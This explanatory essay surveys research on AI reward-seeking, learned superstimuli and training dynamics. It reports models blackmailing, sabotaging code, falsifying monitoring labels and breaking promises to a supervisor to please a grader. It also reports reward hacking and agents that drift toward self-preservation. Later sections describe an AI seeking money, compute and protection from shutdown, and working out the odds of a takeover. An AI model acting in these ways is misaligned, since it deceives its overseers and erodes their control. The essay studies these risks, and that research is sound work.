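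They also trained models on documents about those values and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. This suggests some of its good conduct was tied to the Claude character and did not fully carry over when the model played another.

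Kutasov and colleagues call several of these results surprising. Yudkowsky and Soares have a point here, since people who knew the training in detail did not foresee its effects. But the surprises were often pleasant, and the researchers used them to decide what to try next, a chance the aliens in the story never get. The experiments mostly used older, mid-sized and small models, and the tests cover only some of the ways a model could go wrong.

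Automated searches have since found fixes for other failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

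However, Anthropic notes that the project did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but that training was also aimed at making the model harmless. This gap is serious if new rewards create new tastes, as Pope's account of ice cream suggests, because a long period of reward for something else, such as passing software tests, could then erode good values.

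The most recent assessment, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, and was explaining why that work is needed. The post gives a judgement from experience rather than a measurement, but it draws on incidents outside the laboratory, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. It is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that most of the obvious training generalised poorly and had to search for the kinds that generalised well.

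The recorded failures still look more like human misconduct than like a taste for something no human would want. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes leading models from several developers sabotaging code, helping with fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring other AIs. But none of these studies were designed to measure tastes, and a model that refused to blackmail anyone in every test could still have strange ones, such as preferring images of static to photographs of kittens.

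## Whether a capable AI would search for or build its own superstimuli

A taste for static does little harm in a model that sees only the images people show it. It could matter more in an AI that chooses its own inputs and works for days without supervision. The argument that such an AI would go after superstimuli has five steps:

1. The AI's learned values respond to cues, and these only partly match what its developers care about.
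2. Some inputs outside its training range would excite those values more strongly than anything inside it.
3. A capable AI could find or make such inputs.
4. The AI chooses between plans according to how strongly they excite its values.
5. Nothing else it values outweighs the attraction.

The first three are fairly easy to accept, given what researchers have already found with reward models and euphorics. An AI that can write software and has access to its own weights could optimise an image against a copy of itself, which is how the euphorics were made. Without that access, it could still vary a text and keep whichever version it preferred. Most of the dispute is about how an AI would choose between plans, and whether its other values would hold it back.

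### Two children

In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker imagined a mother whose son is neglecting school. She can make him care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. While he is young, the two versions of the boy behave much alike.

The boy who cares only about getting a high score from his mother behaves less well as he gets cleverer, because he learns how she judges his plans. She has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates plans that involve the teacher, so the boy studies less and spends more time near the gym. Eventually he discovers that scribbling a certain sequence on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, would make his model of his mother return a score of 10 million. Good behaviour scores only 8 or 9, so he starts scribbling instead.

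The boy who cares about working hard could become just as clever, but he would have no use for the scribbles because he can see that they involve no work. He could still make a terrible mistake. One reader suggested that he might read about the brain, decide that surgery would cure his distraction, and ask a friend to operate. Turner accepted this, but pointed out that the boy would come across such an error by accident, while his counterpart searches for errors deliberately.

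The wider the search, the more strongly it favours overrated options. Someone who chooses between three research projects in a bad mood may waste a month, but if they searched all possible plans for the one they would rate highest, they would almost certainly end up with one that exploited a flaw in their judgement. Turner thinks that people don't search like this, and that a sensible AI wouldn't either.

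He concludes that values don't have to hold up under every possible input. His example is a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this and starts out somewhere else, he can stay away from the house and try to fix the fault. People who don't keep biscuits at home use the same kind of foresight. An AI that wants its programs to work, and knows that a certain image would distract it from them, has a reason not to look at the image.

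This is a good answer to inputs that only seem to satisfy a value. It helps much less when the AI values the cue itself, because foresight would then only help it get more of the cue. Turner often uses valuing sweets as an example of an ordinary, imperfect value, and a sweet with twice the flavour would not trick someone who has that value.

### Imitation diamonds and a paper moon

Nate Soares raised a related problem with Turner's proposal for an AI that makes diamonds. Turner had suggested taking a model that already understands the world and rewarding it whenever it collects a diamond. Soares expected it to learn instead to want a range of things that went with diamonds in training, such as glitter, stones cut in a particular style, or being near a diamond. Making it intelligent would require other kinds of training, which would add further wants. Once the AI was powerful enough to satisfy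 all these wants as fully as possible, it might do so with something other than diamonds.

An AI built to make diamonds could fill a warehouse with substitutes its developers never wanted, even if it values real diamonds most. Suppose it values a diamond at 10 points and a cut-glass bead at 6, and that a diamond takes 50 units of energy to make while a bead takes 1. With 1,000 units it can make 20 diamonds, worth 200 points, or 1,000 beads, worth 6,000. The bead isn't a superstimulus, because the AI values it less than a diamond. The AI makes beads because they yield more points per unit of energy, much as people sometimes choose processed food because it is cheaper.

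Soares also thinks nobody can tell which wants would survive once the AI reflected on the conflicts between them. Most people could not bring themselves to kill 100,000 others one at a time, yet a person might still drop a nuclear bomb that killed as many. Someone who noticed this inconsistency could resolve it by caring more about distant people or less about nearby ones. Similarly, an AI that liked both diamonds and glitter could come to favor either. This uncertainty is a reason not to count on the AI choosing diamonds, but it gives little reason to expect it to choose glitter.

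Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that Turner's two designs differ. Turner had sketched a short program for an AI that cares about diamonds. The program starts with no plan, generates five possible changes, keeps the first one it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats. Shah pointed out that this is also a search for plans that score highly on an internal evaluator.

Turner replied that the two designs would generate different plans, because training had rewarded them for different things. An animal welfare campaigner and a businessman, for example, come up with different plans rather than ranking the same list differently. Shah answered that everything then depends on the training, which might produce, for example, a boy who values difficult challenges and keeps signing up for harder courses while his grades keep falling. Turner admitted that he had no precise definition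 of the distinction.

The two boys are probably better seen as the ends of a scale. An AI that improves its plans five ideas at a time is unlikely to come across the blackboard scribbles, but one that runs for months in thousands of copies considers many more ideas. Turner also allows that pursuing one value can lead an agent to misapply another. Someone who wants a gold laptop may persuade themselves that buying it stimulates the economy, because that argument appeals to their wish to help people. In this way, a person or an AI could produce a superstimulus for part of itself without planning to.

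Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued that an AI wouldn't deliberately deceive itself about something it valued. If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, which Byrnes thinks is cool, he wouldn't make himself believe that a paper circle taped to his ceiling was the moon. He would judge that plan by his present values, and it wouldn't save the moon.

A commenter replied that the same mechanism protects mistakes. Someone who has always taken the paper circle for the moon will judge any correction by a value that refers to paper, so giving up a circle within reach for a distant rock will seem like a loss. The commenter compared this to people who say they value peace in their group but really just avoid conflict, leave every quarrel unsettled, and don't want to be told so. Byrnes agreed that people fail in roughly this way and that an AI could too. An AI that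 already values a cue for its own sake will tend to judge corrections in the cue's favor, so developers would do better to correct the mistake before the AI can resist.

### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau worked out what idealised agents would do if they could fake their own inputs. These agents have unlimited computing power and learn about an unknown environment by acting in it. The environment contains a "delusion box", which lets an agent change its inputs before it receives them.

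| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The highest possible reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Inputs that show it has reached a goal | Fakes those inputs |
| Prediction-seeker | To predict its inputs correctly | Makes them easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeker | To learn as much as it can about the environment | Leaves it alone, since the box would only show the agent what it had put there |

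Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's program, so that the agent could in effect die. Under reasonable assumptions, the reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. The box already gives it the maximum reward at every moment, so it can gain more only by surviving longer.

These results follow from how Ring and Orseau defined the agents, because the three that use the box all have goals that depend on their inputs. In the same year, Daniel Dewey described an agent that uses its present values to judge the futures it predicts. If its goal is to get diamonds, it predicts that the box would give it a pleasing signal but no diamonds, so it gives that plan a low score. This deals with faked inputs but not with flaws in the values. Turner notes that an agent that judges futures by a faulty measure of diamonds, and tries to maximize that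 measure, will look for futures that exploit the fault.

Much simpler agents can get stuck on a shortcut without understanding it. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes small reinforcement learners that earned reward for keeping hunger-like needs satisfied. They could do this by solving a task or, more easily, by pressing a button that reset the needs. They learned to press the button and stopped solving the task, although solving it would have earned them more reward. They settled for an easy option instead of seeking the highest score, and they had no way to foresee this and avoid it. The follow-up tested whether a reward function found by automated search would hold up better than a hand-designed one, but a shortcut broke the automatically found one too.

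### Models that follow the grader

Researchers can now use language models to test which boy training tends to produce. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a reward model or a program that runs its code. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because a model trying to score well and one trying to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

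The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of meetings. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing code and the users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. In the second set, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is

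grader gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it − how often it uses that style when the other party prefers it

A model that ignored both graders and users would have a gap of zero. The conflict between their preferences matters because a model told only that graders like a style might reasonably guess that users like it too.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and a fictional European law.

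In a further experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task it could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

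In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version therefore mostly broke its promise when it believed the leadership wanted honesty, and mostly kept it when it believed the leadership wanted the task done. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports that the late version broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it had read any documents. Its behaviour barely changed when it came to believe that the grader rewards task completion, but it became honest when it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty.

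The method passed a reasonable check. The researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the largest gaps for each version favoured the party it was trained to please. A version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model.

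A strongly reward-seeking model could still defeat the measure. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that sided with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. They caution that the results apply only to the kinds of coding and honesty tests they used.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. It probably went through much less of that training than o3 did, which might explain the difference, but nobody has shown that it does.

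### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A trait can spread through training even if it earns nothing. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), reward depended only on the quality of an answer, and the researchers arranged for a second, useless trait to go along with quality. The useless trait became more common. When they arranged for it to go along with poor quality, it became rarer. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, predicts this. In its simplest form it is

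change in the average trait = covariance of reward and trait ÷ average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers are good and earn a reward of 1, the other half are bad and earn 0, and 60 per cent of the good answers and 40 per cent of the bad ones mention a grader. The covariance between mentioning a grader and reward is 0.05, and the average reward is 0.5, so one round of selection raises the share of answers that mention a grader by 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent. A model could pick up an odd taste in the same way, even if no developer rewarded it. But training can't select a trait that never appears in any answer.

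Training may also directly reinforce thinking about the grader. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because a habit suited to one kind of task is reinforced only on that kind, while working out what the grader rewards is reinforced on every kind.

Suppose each kind of task has its own useful habit with a starting weight of 0.1, thinking about the grader has a starting weight of 0.0001, and each reinforcement multiplies a weight by 1.05. After 200 rounds on one kind of task, both weights have grown about 17,000-fold, so the habit is still 1,000 times stronger. If we spread the 200 rounds evenly over ten kinds of task, each habit is reinforced only 20 times and reaches 0.27, while thinking about the grader is reinforced in all 200 rounds and reaches 1.7.

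Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If so, developers face a tradeoff, because varied training is also the usual way to widen a model's shaping range and stop it relying on a poor cue.

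### Whether a high score is a superstimulus

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A program for a boat-racing game hacked its reward by spinning in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, though it had no concept of reward. A model that considers cheating but does the work properly because it decides the grader would catch it is reward-seeking without hacking.

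Neither is automatically the pursuit of a superstimulus. On a pass-or-fail test, a program that cheats gets the same mark as one that works, so the cheat is a counterfeit that produces no stronger response than usual. To be a superstimulus for the model, a score would have to be higher than honest work ever earns, and the model would have to seek high scores for their own sake. A reward model can give a score that high, as the one that rated gibberish far above GPT-5's answers did.

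The experiments on o3 don't establish the model's goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that values approval in itself and one that seeks it only to avoid retraining or to gain influence later. The first resembles a person who wants sweetness, while the second is more like a snack company, which studies people's responses to sweetness without necessarily sharing them. In either case, the results support the idea that training can tie a model's behaviour to a cue for good work, but they don't show a model looking for more extreme versions of that cue.

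Anthropic researchers have built a model that comes closer, by deliberately training it to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew users would dislike the result. It then exploited five errors that the researchers had left out of this training, as well as new ones they introduced only during testing. This shows that a language model can learn to pursue a grader's errors in general, but not whether ordinary training would produce such a model.

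*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, set its own reward. The model scored each of its answers from 0 to 9, and training reinforced the answers it scored highly. All 60 runs started from the same model, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some talked about bliss or love for the universe, one began announcing that its draft deserved "a full Band 10/10", and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense.

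That boast is about as close as this work comes to a model building a superstimulus for its own judgement. The training procedure produced it without the model planning it, just as training produces flattery in a chatbot that drifts towards it. The variety of the results also suggests that, for a model this small, chance strongly affects which superstimulus emerges.

### Contentment or a secure supply

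An AI that found a powerful superstimulus might seek nothing else. A square of static takes very little memory or electricity, so an AI that wanted only that could be content on one computer, ignoring its work as the small agents with the reset button did. This would be a nuisance to its developers, who would notice and replace it. They would then keep the models whose tastes did not interfere with visible work, including any that indulged those tastes only when nobody was checking.

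The more dangerous possibility is an AI that tries to secure its supply. A person addicted to heroin has to find money and a seller, and an AI that depended on people for its stimulus might want money, computers and protection from being switched off. If it has a 1 per cent chance of being shut down each year and cares equally about every future year, it can expect about 100 years of its stimulus. Cutting that risk to 0.1 per cent would raise the figure to about 1,000 years. Even a modest appetite can therefore give an AI a strong reason to seek control, as it did for Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner.

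Much depends on how far ahead the AI's wants extend. A model that cares only about the current conversation gains nothing from a safer future. Ren and colleagues did not test whether models would act to keep euphorics beyond the current conversation.

It also matters whether the desire can be satisfied. People eventually get full, but an AI that valued each extra copy of an image as much as the last would always want more. A captured AI might also still be able to plan, since the euphoric images left models' test scores roughly unchanged.

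Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes the second possibility seriously, though it calls its analysis speculative. It treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives centred on doing well in training and tests. It argues that current models increasingly show these motives when they hard-code the answers to tests, train on the test data or play down problems in their work, and that such motives could eventually lead an AI to take control from people.

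### Satisfying cheap preferences on purpose

If an AI might take drastic steps to satisfy a want, developers could satisfy that want themselves. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such wants to hunger. Good people get hungry, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

Developers could satisfy an AI that wants a high reward with few resources. At the end of each task, they could calculate an update to its weights as if it had earned the maximum reward, but never apply the update. The AI would get this reward as long as nobody caught it undermining the developers' control, and it might get a small bonus for good work. To find out what the AI wants and how much is enough, developers would offer it choices between a guaranteed reward and a gamble, and see when it stopped taking the gamble.

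Promising an AI a large reward for cooperating can raise the chance of success it would need before attempting a takeover. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one 0, and ordinary work 0.5. It should try once it thinks its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If developers promise it 0.99 and it is 95 per cent sure they will keep their word, cooperation is worth 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, so it should wait until its chance of success is above 94 per cent.

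Redwood Research does not expect this to restrain a vastly superhuman AI, which might well be that confident. Redwood hopes to get honest work from earlier systems, especially on safety research that people can't easily check.

The plan could also backfire if the AI has other unwanted desires besides the one that is easy to satisfy. Suppose 90 per cent of an AI's unwanted motivation is for reward and 10 per cent is for power. Once its desire for reward is satisfied, its desire for power may become the main remaining influence on its decisions. A satisfied AI might also work less hard. Developers could train it to keep trying, but that training might teach it not to be satisfied by the reward they give it.

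Another drawback of a preference that is easy to satisfy is that outsiders can satisfy it too. If developers can keep an AI loyal with an image that is easy to produce, a stranger who works out which image it likes might be able to bribe it. Similarly, the offer of euphoric images made models slightly more willing to break their own rules.

Developers also need to know what the AI wants, and asking it may not be enough. A Redwood Research author explained the plan to Claude Opus 4.6 and twice offered it a choice between a $50 donation to a charity and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It generally denied having preferences of its own, and in one of the two trials it declined to choose. Its denials may be true, or it may have learned that admitting to such wants is discouraged.
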